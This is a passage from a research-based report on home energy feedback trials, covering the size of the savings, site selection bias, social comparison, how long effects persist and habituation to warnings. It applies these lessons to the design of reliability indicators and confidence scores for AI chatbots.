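The results include households that threw the reports away, so they measure the effect of sending reports, which is smaller than the effect of reading them. A company that adds a confidence score to a chatbot likewise needs to measure the effect across all users, including the many who will never look at the score.

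### Estimates of the saving

Three reviews have combined the results of many energy feedback studies. *The Effects of Feedback on Energy Conservation*, by Karlin, Zinger and Ford, covered 42 studies published between 1976 and 2010. The overall correlation (r) between getting feedback and saving energy was 0.071, where 0 would mean no effect, and individual results ranged from −0.080 to 0.480. With two groups of equal size, an r of 0.071 means that their average energy use differs by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. It does not mean a saving of 7.1%.

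*Information strategies and energy conservation behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) analysed 156 trials from 1975 to 2012 and found an average saving of 7.4%. Results ranged from a 55% fall in electricity use to a rise of more than 18%. *Incentivising households to reduce their electricity consumption* (Buckley, 2018) covered only studies from 2005 onwards and included reports by utilities and governments as well as journal articles. Allcott had the most uniform evidence, the first-year results of 111 randomised trials of home energy reports with 8.6 million households.

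| Source | Evidence | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Delmas and colleagues | All 156 trials | 7.4% |
| Delmas and colleagues | 75 trials with the weakest controls | 9.6% |
| Delmas and colleagues | 22 trials with the best controls | 2.0% |
| Buckley | 105 estimates, all counted equally | 3.4% |
| Buckley | The same estimates, weighted by number of households | 1.9% |
| Allcott | First 10 sites for home energy reports | 1.7% |
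| Allcott | All 111 trials of home energy reports | 1.3% |

The best-controlled trials had a control group and accounted for the weather and household characteristics. Reviews that give more weight to careful or large studies produce estimates close to that for the reports. A saving of 1.3% is about half a kilowatt-hour a day, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb uses in eight hours.

Some of the spread comes from differences in what the studies tested. The reviews cover reports, in-home displays, price changes and visits from energy advisers. In the analysis by Delmas and colleagues, trials with home visits or personal advice saved 13.5% on average, the most of any type. Estimates for a single type of feedback also shrink when large studies get more weight. In Buckley's review, real-time feedback saved 4.7% when every estimate counted equally and 2.9% after weighting.

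### Why the early estimates were too high

Small trials are one source of inflated savings estimates. With a few dozen households, a family on holiday or a broken freezer can shift the average by several percent in either direction. If researchers publish the large savings but not the disappointing results, the published average will be too high. Buckley concluded that this bias could inflate the average in her sample by up to a factor of two, and that weighting trials by size reduces it. Delmas and colleagues saw no clear sign of this bias in their sample.

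Relying on volunteers can also inflate estimates of savings. In two thirds of Buckley's estimates, households had chosen to take part, and savings tended to be larger in those trials. Suppose that a fifth of households would volunteer and save 6% from feedback, while the rest would save 0.5%. A trial with volunteers would find a saving of 6%, but sending the same feedback to everyone would save 1.6%. Randomly assigning the volunteers to receive feedback or not doesn't solve this, because the result is accurate only for people like them. The same problem would arise in a test of a confidence display that users had to switch on.

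Weak controls also let researchers mistake other changes for savings, as could easily have happened at the Oregon cooperative. When Delmas and colleagues separated the aspects of study design, trials that accounted for household characteristics reported savings about six or seven percentage points smaller, but having a control group was not by itself associated with smaller savings. Careful studies also tend to be large and run by utilities, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from any one feature.

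Short trials may add to the problem. Nearly 60% of the trials in the same review lasted three months or less, and in the fullest analysis, each extra month was associated with savings about 0.12 percentage points lower. But this analysis compares different trials, and the longer ones may have differed in other ways. Only studies that follow the same households can show whether savings shrink over time.

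### Favourable first sites

Large randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but their results can still mislead. By the end of 2010, Allcott had data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to use Opower's reports. The average saving was 1.7%. The ten trials took place in different parts of the country and used nearly the same treatment, which would normally make them a good basis for predicting results elsewhere.

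He used these data to predict the savings at the next 101 sites, adjusting for measurable differences that affect savings, such as whether homes had electric heating and how their use compared with their neighbours'. One method of adjustment overestimated the later savings by 0.64 percentage points and the other by 0.40. These errors are large compared with the average saving of 1.31% over all the sites. The adjustments also didn't help to predict which of the later sites would do better than others. Across the whole country, an error of half a percentage point would overstate the first year's savings by about $690 million.

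Allcott calls this site selection bias, which means that the places that adopt or test a programme first differ from the rest in ways that change its effect. He found several reasons for it:

- Utilities often started with their heaviest users, who had more to save, and extended the programme to lighter users later.
- Richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the reports sooner, and their residents responded more.
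- Utilities owned by investors mostly waited until others had shown that the reports worked. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they trusted the company less.

Each site's estimate was sound for its own customers, and starting where savings are largest makes business sense. But repeating a trial helps to predict wider results only if the trial sites resemble the places that will use the programme later. Good results from ten companies keen to test a reliability indicator could overstate its effect elsewhere in the same way.

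### Whether the comparison itself matters

These averages are for whole reports, which combine a comparison with neighbours, a record of the household's own use and advice on saving. J-PAL's *Reducing energy and water use through information and social comparisons* suggests that getting a report may also work as a reminder. A trial that compares households that get reports with households that don't cannot show which of these reduces energy use.

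A theory of feedback that Kluger and DeNisi proposed in 1996, and that Karlin and colleagues draw on, gives good reason to expect the comparison with neighbours to matter. It holds that feedback changes behaviour when it draws attention to a gap between what people do and a standard they care about. Few people know whether 15 kilowatt-hours a day is a lot, and their neighbours' use gives them a standard. But people can also close the gap by changing the standard, rejecting the feedback or leaving the situation, none of which saves energy.

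The reviews don't show a clear benefit from comparison with neighbours. In the analysis by Delmas and colleagues, households saved 11.5% on average in trials that used comparison, against 7.4% across all trials, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the size and design of the trials. In Buckley's weighted averages, households saved 1.7% with comparison alone and 2.0% with comparison plus a message of approval or disapproval, close to the average for all kinds of feedback and incentives. However, these figures come from different trials, which varied in their households and methods as well as in the message.

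*Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) provides better evidence, from an experiment that varied only the message. Some people got information about what their neighbours did, others got different reasons to save energy, and the information about neighbours changed behaviour the most. The researchers had also surveyed 810 Californians, who rated other people's behaviour as the least important reason for their own decisions to save energy. Yet their beliefs about what others did predicted their behaviour better than the other beliefs measured. People seem not to notice this influence, so asking chatbot users whether a comparison would affect them would be a poor way to find out.

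Comparison with neighbours may also be less effective when people don't pay for their own energy. Myers and Souza, in *Social comparison nudges without monetary incentives*, sent comparison reports to tenants in a college residence who did not pay for their energy. The tenants' demand for heating barely changed, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average thermostat change of more than 0.36 °F. Cherry, McEvoy and Mohr, in *Promoting Energy Conservation*, also found comparisons less effective when rent included electricity. Perhaps a comparison works partly by showing people that they could save money. If so, it may do little for an employee who uses a chatbot at work and won't be harmed by its mistakes.

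### Light users and the smiling face

Comparing people with an average has an obvious risk, since about half of them may already be doing better than it. If everyone moved the same fraction, k, of the way towards the average, then for each household:

new use = old use + k × (average use − old use)

If every household moved to the average, total use would not change, because the total excess above the average equals the total shortfall below it. A comparison with the average saves energy only if heavy users cut more in total than light users add.

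Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested feedback that compared households with their neighbours, using 290 households in San Marcos, California. They read the electricity meters and left two messages on each front door, a week apart. Every message gave the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. Half the households, chosen at random, also got a hand-drawn face, smiling if their use was below average and sad if it was above.

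The table shows energy use in kilowatt-hours a day. The later change covers the three weeks after the second message and includes only households that had stayed on the same side of the average.

| Household | Message | Before | After first message | Change | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 | −1.03 |
| Above average | Comparison and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 | −1.23 |
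| Below average | Comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Below average | Comparison and smiling face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 | +0.10 |

With the comparison alone, heavy users cut back, but light users increased their use, an increase psychologists call a boomerang effect. Because there were more light users than heavy ones, the two changes almost cancelled out, and the average household saved only 0.05 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.4%. Among households that also got a face, light users barely changed their use, and the average saving was 0.62 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 4%.

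This experiment became very influential. In a later article with the same title, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) describe how two entrepreneurs turned the idea into Opower, whose reports had by then reached more than 60 million households. But the evidence for the boomerang effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Every household got a comparison, so there was no control group to show what light users would have done without one.

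Households with below-average use might well have used more later anyway. Some are below average in a given fortnight because the family is away or has had no reason to run the air conditioning, and their use rises when life returns to normal. Likewise, some heavy users have had an unusual fortnight, and their use will fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it produces the same pattern as a boomerang effect.

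*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) tested this explanation in two studies of students' eating habits, one on fruit and the other on unhealthy snacks. Each study divided students into those above and below average, then gave only half of each group a comparison. The comparison had no effect in either study. The result may not apply to electricity use, but it shows why the missing control group matters.

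The researchers drew faces for a random half of the households, so regression to the mean cannot explain the effect of the face. Among light users, the increase was 0.65 kilowatt-hours smaller with a face than without one. The published averages and test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.5 for this difference, so it could be chance. In the later period, the difference was 0.88 kilowatt-hours, with an interval that only just excludes zero. The face may have helped, but about 80 light users in each group were too few to be sure.

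Much larger trials give less reason to worry that light users will increase their use. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) used data from 600,000 households. After getting reports, the tenth of households that had used the least electricity cut their use by 0.3%. Opower's ratings might have prevented an increase, so Allcott compared households just on either side of the line between two ratings. These households used almost the same amount of energy but got different degrees of approval. Their later use did not differ significantly, which suggests that approval did not matter much.

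This method is also limited because it compares a warmer rating with a cooler one, rather than with no rating at all. The warmer rating made no detectable difference. Costa and Kahn used the same method in California, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. A plain comparison with neighbours may therefore encourage people who use less energy to use more, and a sign of approval may prevent this, but neither effect is well established.

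### Who responds

Heavy users respond most. In Allcott's 2011 analysis, households saved 2.0% on average, but the tenth with the highest use saved 6.3% and the tenth with the lowest use saved 0.3%. Heavy users have more to cut, such as a pool pump or electric heating, and the comparison shows them a larger gap. At the first ten sites, households told they used 10 kilowatt-hours a day more than their neighbours saved almost one percentage point more than households with average use.

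Heavy users are also more likely to resent the message. In California, households that used more than their neighbours were 65% more likely to opt out of the reports, although only 2% of all recipients did so. In a survey of about 1,000 recipients, 36% disliked the reports or felt indifferent to them, and heavy users were more negative than light ones. As the theory would predict, some people respond to the gap between their use and their neighbours' by saving energy, and others by rejecting the feedback.

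Savings also varied with political outlook. Costa and Kahn linked the electricity records of about 82,000 households to voter registration, donations to environmental groups and sign-ups for renewable power. Liberals who donated, bought renewable power and lived in liberal areas saved 3.6%, compared with 1.1% for conservatives who neither donated nor bought renewable power and lived in conservative areas. This is an extreme comparison, because the first group makes up less than 1% of the households. Registered liberals in liberal areas, a quarter of the sample, saved 2.1%.

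Costa and Kahn claimed in the first version of their paper, in April 2010, that home energy reports led some conservative households to use more energy. The revised version instead estimates that conservatives saved less than liberals. Schultz and colleagues still repeated the original claim in 2018. They also gave Opower's average savings as 2% to 5%, well above the 1.3% in Allcott's 111 trials.

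### What a comparison could show AI users

An AI company could build several versions of the neighbour comparison, though each has a problem that the electricity meter does not. It could show users how often they accept answers compared with other people, how often others open the sources, or how many people rejected the answer on the screen.

The closest equivalent to kilowatt-hours is the share of AI answers a user accepts, but a lower share isn't necessarily better. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. One user accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 80 at random, which on average includes 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Both accept 80%, so they would look equally careful in a comparison with other users. If the average user accepted 70%, the first user could get below that only by rejecting right answers.

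Comparing how often people check answers makes more sense, because checking can reveal errors without leading people to reject right answers. A company can see from a chatbot's records whether someone opened a link, but not whether they searched elsewhere, and searching online was among the most common ways of checking in the survey by Warren and colleagues. So a user who had looked up every answer in another window could get a message saying that she checked less than other people.

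The greater danger is that the average user checks very little, so displaying the average could make the most careful users check less. In the experiment with the invented chatbot Theta, people opened a source in 26% of cases, but most never opened one and a minority always did. If the product had displayed that average and everyone had moved a quarter of the way towards it, those who never checked would have opened sources in 6.5% of cases, and those who always checked would have dropped to 81.5%. The average would have stayed at 26%.

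The real outcome could be worse, because checking less is easier than checking more. If only the people who always checked had changed how often they did so, the average would have fallen to about 23%. They might stop checking if they were told, accurately, that most people never open the sources. A manager who circulates figures on how many AI suggestions each employee accepts could create a similar risk. An employee who learns that her colleagues accept far more than she does may conclude that she is slow or overcautious, even if she is the only one catching the errors.

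Energy reports suggest two possible remedies. One is to compare people with a group that checks carefully instead of with the average, just as the Californian reports compared households with the fifth of their neighbours who used the least energy. The other is to praise people who already check more than most. Both would encourage checking, but could lead people to waste time checking answers that are almost certainly right. It would be better to praise people for checking high-stakes or low-confidence answers than for checking in general.

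Unlike other comparisons, showing how many people accepted a particular answer is also a reliability indicator. It could help if other users rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. In the experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, people who saw no hedges agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones, but most agreed with both. The exact percentages would have been informative, but a note that most users agreed would have appeared beside right and wrong answers alike. With Theta, people who saw only its answers accepted the wrong ones more often than the right ones, so showing other people's choices would have favoured the wrong answers.

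A company could instead show what people found when they checked. A message such as "users who checked answers about drug doses found a mistake in one of every eight" would give people both a reason to check and an example to follow. But the figure could be misleading, because people tend to check answers they already suspect, which may contain more errors than the rest, and they can miss mistakes when they check. To get a fair estimate, the company would have to choose answers at random, much as utilities choose households, and have someone competent check them.

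## How long the effect of energy reports lasts

When a utility stops sending home energy reports after about two years, households' electricity savings shrink by only 10% to 20% a year. But the effect of the first few reports would probably disappear within a few months if no more arrived. Both findings come from Allcott and Rogers, whose trial covered three sites for four to five years.

### How the trial worked

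The three sites, one in the upper Midwest and two on the West Coast, had Opower's longest-running programmes. Reports came monthly or quarterly. The utilities randomly assigned about 36,000 households to get reports for about two years and then stop, 71,000 to keep getting them, and 127,000 to get none.

Comparing the stopped group with the households that never got reports shows how much of the saving persists, and comparing it with the continued group shows what further reports add. If people had stopped responding to the reports after two years, further reports would have made no difference.

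At two sites, utility staff read the meters once a month. At the third site, the meters recorded electricity use daily, so the researchers could see how households responded in the days after each report arrived.

### Saving and backsliding

The first report reached households at this third site around 24 October 2008. By 3 November, they were using 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day less than households without reports, a saving of just over 1%. Households on the quarterly schedule had lost about half of this saving by early January. When their second report arrived later that month, they cut their use again.

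Allcott and Rogers call this pattern "action and backsliding". Each of the first four reports reduced energy use by about 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day. Households that received quarterly reports then backslid at a rate that would have cancelled the reduction in just over three months. Just before the fifth report arrived, these households were saving 0.35 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with the 0.79 they would have saved if they had kept up every reduction.

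From the fifth report on, energy use fell less than a fifth as much after each report arrived as it had after the first four. Yet the average saving at the site grew from 0.44 kilowatt-hours a day in the first year to 0.64 in the second, so the smaller drops don't show that the reports had stopped working. Households habituated to the arrival of reports, but they also seem to have lost less of the saving between reports. The change was probably gradual, since the researchers used their own judgment in choosing the fourth report as the dividing line.

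Similarly, people might react less to an AI warning each time they see it but still check more answers than they did before the warnings were introduced. A researcher who measured only how long people paused at the warning would miss the increase in checking.

The backsliding suggests that early reports work mainly as reminders. If people had simply learned something useful from the first report, they could keep using it, and the saving would last. Allcott and Rogers think it is less likely that the backsliding comes from people trying the tips and dropping the ones that aren't worth the trouble, because it began less than two weeks after a report arrived, too soon for electricity bills to show whether an effort had saved energy. Their surveys also suggest that people put more effort into things they already did to save energy, rather than trying new ones.

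### After the reports stop

The table shows the average saving at each site in kilowatt-hours a day. The last three columns cover the two to three years after the utility stopped sending reports to some of the households.

| Site | Second year of reports | Later saving, reports stopped | Later saving, reports continued | Extra saving from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 57% |
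| Northwest | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 49% |
| Southwest | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 61% |

Households that stopped getting reports were still saving about 2% of their electricity. Those that kept getting them saved 50% to 60% more than that, so people were still responding after two years. At the two West Coast sites, where reports came as often as before, savings in the group still getting reports kept growing. In the Midwest, the utility cut back to two reports a year, and that group's savings began to shrink slightly.

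The stopped group's saving fell by between 0.09 and 0.18 kilowatt-hours a day with each year that passed, or roughly 10% to 20% of what it had been. If the same share disappears every year, the saving after t years is

E(t) = E₀ × (1 − d)^t

where E₀ is the saving when the reports stop and d is the share lost each year. The time it takes for half the saving to disappear is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − d), which is 6.6 years if d is 10% and 3.1 years if d is 20%.

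Allcott and Rogers used a straight line instead, in which households lose the same number of kilowatt-hours each year and the saving reaches zero after five to ten years. The table compares the share of the original saving that remains under each assumption:

| Years since the last report | Same share lost each year (10%) | Same amount lost each year (10%) | Same share lost each year (20%) | Same amount lost each year (20%) |
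|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 73% | 70% | 51% | 40% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The trial followed the groups whose reports had stopped for less than three years, and the two assumptions give similar results over that time. Their results differ greatly after five or ten years, but these data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

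Other evaluations have found both slower and faster decay. *Long-Run Savings and Cost-Effectiveness of Home Energy Report Programs* (Khawaja and Stewart, 2017), a review for the consultancy Cadmus, lists five estimates, including the three from Allcott and Rogers. The lowest is 11% a year, from three years of data at Puget Sound Energy in Washington State. The highest is 32% a year, from one year of data in Sacramento, which would halve the saving in 1.8 years. Allcott and Rogers mention that consultants also evaluated their sites, so some of these estimates may cover the same households, and part of the range could come from differences in method and timing.

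### Why a few reports are not enough

All five estimates are for households that had received reports for about two years. Savings decayed four to eight times faster between the first four reports. Allcott and Rogers estimate that a single report would save a household 23 kilowatt-hours in total before its effect disappeared. Two years of reports would save about 1,000 to 1,750 kilowatt-hours, and 2.5 to 4 times as much per dollar as a single report. The single-report figure is a projection, because every household at the site with daily readings got another report within about three months.

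According to Khawaja and Stewart, households in a Connecticut trial received monthly reports for six months, and 83% of the saving had disappeared five months after the last one. At a rate of 20% a year, only about 9% would have disappeared in that time. At the site with daily readings, the cycle of saving and backsliding flattened after four reports, and the Connecticut households had received six. So even when households respond more steadily to each report, the saving may not last after the reports stop.

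Applying the slower rate to a short programme can overstate its savings. Khawaja and Stewart give the example of a programme that sends reports for one year, saves 100 kilowatt-hours per household, and then loses 20% of the saving each year. Its total savings would be 100 + 80 + 64 + ... = 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 kilowatt-hours per household. But the 20% comes from programmes that lasted about twice as long, and the saving may well fade faster after only one year of reports.

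Households keep saving some electricity after the reports stop. Regulators had often counted only the savings made while reports were arriving. For the groups whose reports stopped, this method would have missed more than half of the electricity saved by the end of the trial.

### Savings that stay with the home

The lasting part of the saving could come from habits, such as turning off lights, or from equipment, such as efficient bulbs and strips that seal draughty windows. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* by looking at what happened when people moved house. They used data from 38 home energy report trials that Opower ran with 21 utilities between 2008 and 2013.

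When a resident moved out, Opower stopped sending reports to that address, but the utility went on reading the meter. The new residents got no reports, whether or not the previous ones had. If homes that used to get reports still used less electricity than homes that never had, the difference probably came from something the previous residents had left behind. This gives a simple calculation:

- saving before the move = habits + equipment
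- saving after the move = equipment
- habits = saving before the move − saving after the move

The researchers applied this method to nearly 140,000 homes whose residents had moved out after receiving at least four reports or, in the control group, after the same length of time. On average, the reports had been arriving for 16 months. Before the move, homes that got reports used 2.1% less electricity than the control group. Afterwards, they used 1.1% less, so 52% of the saving had stayed with the home. The standard error is 13 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 78%. An earlier version of the paper, *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (2017), put the share at 35% to 55%.

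The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The reports did not affect who moved or when. This seems safe, because homes with and without reports changed hands at almost the same rate and had used similar amounts of electricity before the trials began.
- The people who moved into the two groups of homes had similar habits. If thrifty buyers preferred homes with better equipment, some of the saving after the move would come from their habits, and the calculation would give equipment too much credit. Brandon and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the improvements were probably too small for buyers to notice and sellers seldom had to disclose their energy bills. But their data identify homes, not people, so they could not check how much electricity the new residents had used before.
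- The equipment stayed in the home and kept working. If people took their efficient bulbs with them, the true share for equipment is higher than 52%.

Differences between homes fit this explanation. In rented homes, the reports saved electricity while the tenants were there, but the researchers could not detect any saving after the tenants left. Tenants often can't alter a home, and they may not stay long enough to recover the cost of an improvement. The reports saved more electricity in homes with electric heating, and most of the additional saving remained after the residents moved out. Sealing a draughty door saves much more electricity in a home with electric heating than in one with gas heating.

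"Habits" here means everything that leaves with the resident, including an efficient refrigerator the resident takes along. The researchers also measured the habit share while reports were still arriving, so it doesn't show how long habits last without them. Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate. Suppose that 52 of every 100 units saved come from equipment that works as well a year later. If the total saving falls to between 80 and 90 units in the first year after the reports stop, the part from habits must fall from 48 to between 28 and 38. Habits would then lose about a fifth to two fifths of their effect in a year, while the total saving falls by only 10 to 20 percent. The two studies cover different households, so this is only an illustration.

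### Small purchases and large ones

Allcott and Rogers found little sign that the reports led households to install new equipment. They compared how often households with and without reports used utility programmes that offer rebates or loans for things like insulation and refrigerators. At one site, 48 of every 1,000 households with reports took part in such a programme over about two years, compared with 44 of every 1,000 without. The difference explained less than 2% of the electricity saved. At another site, light bulbs were the only item that households with reports claimed significantly more often.

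Brandon and colleagues argue that these programmes are a poor measure of what people buy. A contractor who installs insulation usually helps the customer claim a large rebate, but few people fill in a rebate form for a cheap draught strip. Their estimate of 52% is precise enough to rule out a share as low as 2%.

The two findings are compatible if households made many small improvements and few large ones. Allcott and Rogers wrote that people might have bought bulbs or window air conditioners without claiming a rebate. They also showed that people backslid quickly after the first reports, which is good evidence that effort produced most of the early saving. Khawaja and Stewart take the backsliding as a sign that habits generally produce most of the saving, but it is weak evidence about the second year, when households have had time to acquire more equipment. Brandon and colleagues found that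 essentially no saving remained after residents moved out of homes that had received three or fewer reports, as one would expect if people acquire equipment gradually.

### Why comparisons fade faster in giving and voting

Charities, tax authorities and election campaigners also tell people what others do, but the effects rarely last. Brandon and colleagues compared how much of the effect remained a year after such messages stopped. The average was 65% in trials on saving energy or water, but 4% in trials on voting, charitable giving, saving money and following rules.

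They explain the gap by what people can do in response. A household can install an efficient shower head once and save water every day, but someone who votes because her neighbours do has to make the effort again at the next election. If this is right, a message's effect should last longer when the message comes with a way to make the new behaviour automatic. They suggest combining messages about voting with an offer of postal ballots for future elections, and messages about giving with a default donation that continues until the donor changes it.

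This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. It uses only a dozen results, and the researchers estimated some of the one-year figures from a fitted curve. The trials also differed in other ways. Energy reports arrived repeatedly for about two years, while a campaign may contact voters only once or twice before an election. People can also practise saving energy every day, but may have to wait a year or more to vote again. One trial on water use doesn't fit the explanation well, because its researchers found no significant saving after the original residents moved, although their sample may have been too small to detect one.

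Evidence from trials that paid people to change their behaviour suggests that habits alone seldom last. *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* summarises ten such trials, on behaviours such as exercising, studying and stopping smoking. Only four found any effect after the payments ended, and only one found an effect after six months. However, *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, an experiment on electricity use at peak hours, found that changing the price led households to form habits of using less.

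The effects of energy reports also seem to last longer than those of most attempts to encourage green behaviour. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) combined results from 42 publications on environmental nudges, which change information or how a choice is presented but leave people free to decide. The effects generally persisted but weakened over time. They were significant up to 60 days after the intervention and varied more after that. The decay of 10% to 20% a year is therefore a favourable case, and developers may not see decay this slow with other kinds of information.

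### What might last when people use AI

These findings suggest that a reliability indicator will have a more lasting effect if it leads people to change something durable, such as a default setting, a checking tool or a work procedure. This is an inference from energy use, not a result from AI experiments. It fits the broader view, described in Behavioral Scientist's *Are Repeat Nudges Effective?*, that lasting change requires a change in people's beliefs, habits or the effort or money a behaviour will take in future. A good checking tool, for example, makes every later check easier.

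A lawyer who sees a warning that a chatbot can invent citations might read its answers more carefully for a week and then return to her old habits, much as households did after their first energy report. Or she might persuade her firm to require that someone look up every citation before filing a brief. That rule could still prevent mistakes after she stopped noticing the warning, and even after she left the firm. A programmer who learns that generated code often has security holes could likewise set up a scanner that runs on all new code.

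Some of these changes will probably last longer than others. A scanner runs without anyone having to remember it, so it is the closest equivalent to a sealed window. A rule about citations is less secure because people may skip it when a deadline is near. Changing a chatbot's settings so that every answer comes with sources is easy and needs no upkeep, but someone still has to open the links, and most people in the experiment with the invented chatbot Theta never did.

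People also need the power to make lasting changes. Employees who can't change the settings of their company's AI tool are like tenants, because they can respond to an indicator only through their own effort. If the comparison holds, the indicator's effect should fade faster for them than for people who control their own tools. A company might therefore get longer-lasting results by showing error information to the managers who choose the settings and procedures, as well as to the employees who read the answers.

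Chatbot designers could also adapt the advice on voting and giving. When a chatbot marks an answer as doubtful, it could offer to check all later answers on that subject against a trusted source. The user would have to decide only once, while the doubt was fresh. Since homes that had received only a few reports showed no lasting change, the chatbot might need to repeat the offer several times before many people accepted it.

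Lasting changes carry risks in AI use that they don't carry in energy use. An efficient bulb saves electricity whenever it is on, but a fixed rule about AI answers can be wrong. Someone who set a chatbot to hide every low-confidence answer would avoid some errors but also keep missing correct answers, perhaps long after forgetting about the setting. A rule can also become outdated. A team that checks only dates, because its current model often gets them wrong, may miss the different mistakes the next model makes. People may also trust a checking tool too much and accept the errors it misses.

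Brandon and colleagues estimate that counting what households spent on equipment would reduce the net benefit of energy reports by 14% to 56%. Similarly, looking up every citation takes time on every brief, and a firm would have to weigh that time against the errors the checking prevents.

Brandon and colleagues suggest that researchers could use employee departures, a rough equivalent of house moves, to see how much of a nudge's effect stays in an organisation. For AI, researchers could study teams in which one member had seen reliability indicators and then left. If the team continued to catch more errors than similar teams, the indicators had probably changed its tools or procedures, or what its other members knew. If the advantage disappeared, it had probably depended on the person who left.

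## What repeated exposure does to displays, warnings and confidence signals

Home energy reports come at most once a month, but a chatbot can show the same disclaimer or confidence score dozens of times a day. With that much repetition, people may stop noticing the signal (habituation) or find out how informative it is (learning). Either can make them respond less, so a company that sees its users checking fewer answers can't tell from this alone which has happened. If people no longer notice a useful warning, changing its appearance or showing it less often may help. But if they have learned that it appears with right and wrong answers alike, the warning needs to be based on better information.

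### How to tell habituation from learning

One way to tell learning from habituation is to change a signal's content but keep its appearance. Suppose a chatbot has shown "90% sure" under nearly every answer for a month, and then shows "40% sure" in the same place and grey type. Someone who has learned what the figure means will be more suspicious of this answer, while someone who has habituated will probably not notice the change.

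Another test is to change the display's appearance but keep its content. A habituated user will tend to look again, because the display is no longer familiar. A user who has learned that the score is a poor guide may also look, but has no reason to act on the score.

The hardest case is a user who stopped reading a score after learning that it was worthless. Like a habituated user, this person would miss the drop to 40%. A redesign would regain their attention for a while, but it would affect their decisions only if they had reason to think the score had improved.

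*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. This is worrying for any product that shows a confidence score in the same spot under every answer, because the occasional low score is the one users most need to see.

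### In-home displays

People tend to pay less attention to in-home displays over time. In *20∶60∶20*, Murtagh, Gatersleben and Uzzell (2014) interviewed 21 English households that had a display, most of them for more than six months. Only four still referred to it. In *Keeping energy visible?*, Hargreaves, Nye and Burgess (2013) followed a British trial for 12 months and found from 11 follow-up interviews that the displays gradually faded into the background of household routines.

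People may also stop using a display because they have learned what they can from it. The householders whom Hargreaves and colleagues interviewed knew more about their electricity use than before, but they had also discovered how little more they could save. The review *Home energy monitors* (van Dam, Bakker and van Hal, 2010) describes a three-month trial in which people used their display less once they understood their own consumption. They said they would use it again when they bought new appliances, which is consistent with having used it to learn. By contrast, a power cord that showed a single socket's electricity use had become a decoration after two months, and all six households that tested it compared it to Christmas lights.

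Van Dam and colleagues followed up a trial in which 304 Dutch volunteers received a display in mid-2008. After four months, each household could keep it or exchange it for a €25 gift certificate. Eleven months later, the researchers had complete meter readings for 54 households, whose average saving had fallen from 7.8% to 1.9%. The figures below for the three groups are adjusted for each household's electricity use before the trial.

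| Household | Number | Saving after 4 months | Saving after 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the display and checked it daily | 14 | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| Kept the display without a daily habit | 12 | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| Returned the display | 28 | 3.9% | −1.0% |
| All | 54 | 7.8% | 1.9% |

Savings also fell in the households that still checked the display every day, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how fast savings declined. Loss of interest in the display therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some households had bought air conditioners, plasma televisions or electric heaters, and others may have returned to old habits while still checking the display.

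The daily checkers were probably keener from the start. They had already saved the most in the first four months, and some of that saving may have been luck that later evened out. The trial also had no group without displays, and households read their own meters. Their results varied so much that the true average saving over 15 months could plausibly be anywhere from about −1% to 5%. The trial is a good reason to distrust results from the first four months, but it is weak evidence of habituation.

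### Security warnings

Vance and colleagues measured attention directly by scanning 15 people's brains while tracking their eye movements on five consecutive days. Participants saw 40 security warnings, such as malware alerts, four times each per day for three seconds at a time, and rated how serious each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others appeared in four versions, with a warning symbol, a red background, a wobble or a zoom.

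People's gaze settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Activity in parts of the brain also declined. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some repeated and some new each day, so they could separate habituation from tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the next day's repetition.

A gap between exposures can help or harm. After the first few home energy reports, households lost part of their energy savings before the next report came. A night without security warnings made people look at them more closely the next morning. People let the behaviour lapse when reminders come too rarely and stop noticing them when they come too often. The best interval between AI warnings is unknown.

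Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. In the eye-tracking results, each additional showing reduced glances at an unchanging warning by about 0.115 and at a changing one by about 0.091. Over the week's 20 showings, that adds up to a loss of about 2.2 glances for the unchanging warning and 1.7 for the changing one. Vance and colleagues call the changing warnings "substantially more resistant to habituation", which seems too strong for a decline only a fifth slower, though activity in two brain regions also declined less. The advantage lasted all week, even though people saw the same four variations repeatedly.

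The researchers argue that habituation is automatic, since attention dropped sharply by the second showing. If so, urging people to concentrate harder will not be enough. However, the participants viewed 260 images a day in a scanner, with nothing at stake. The experiment measured whether they looked at the warnings, not whether they would have heeded them.

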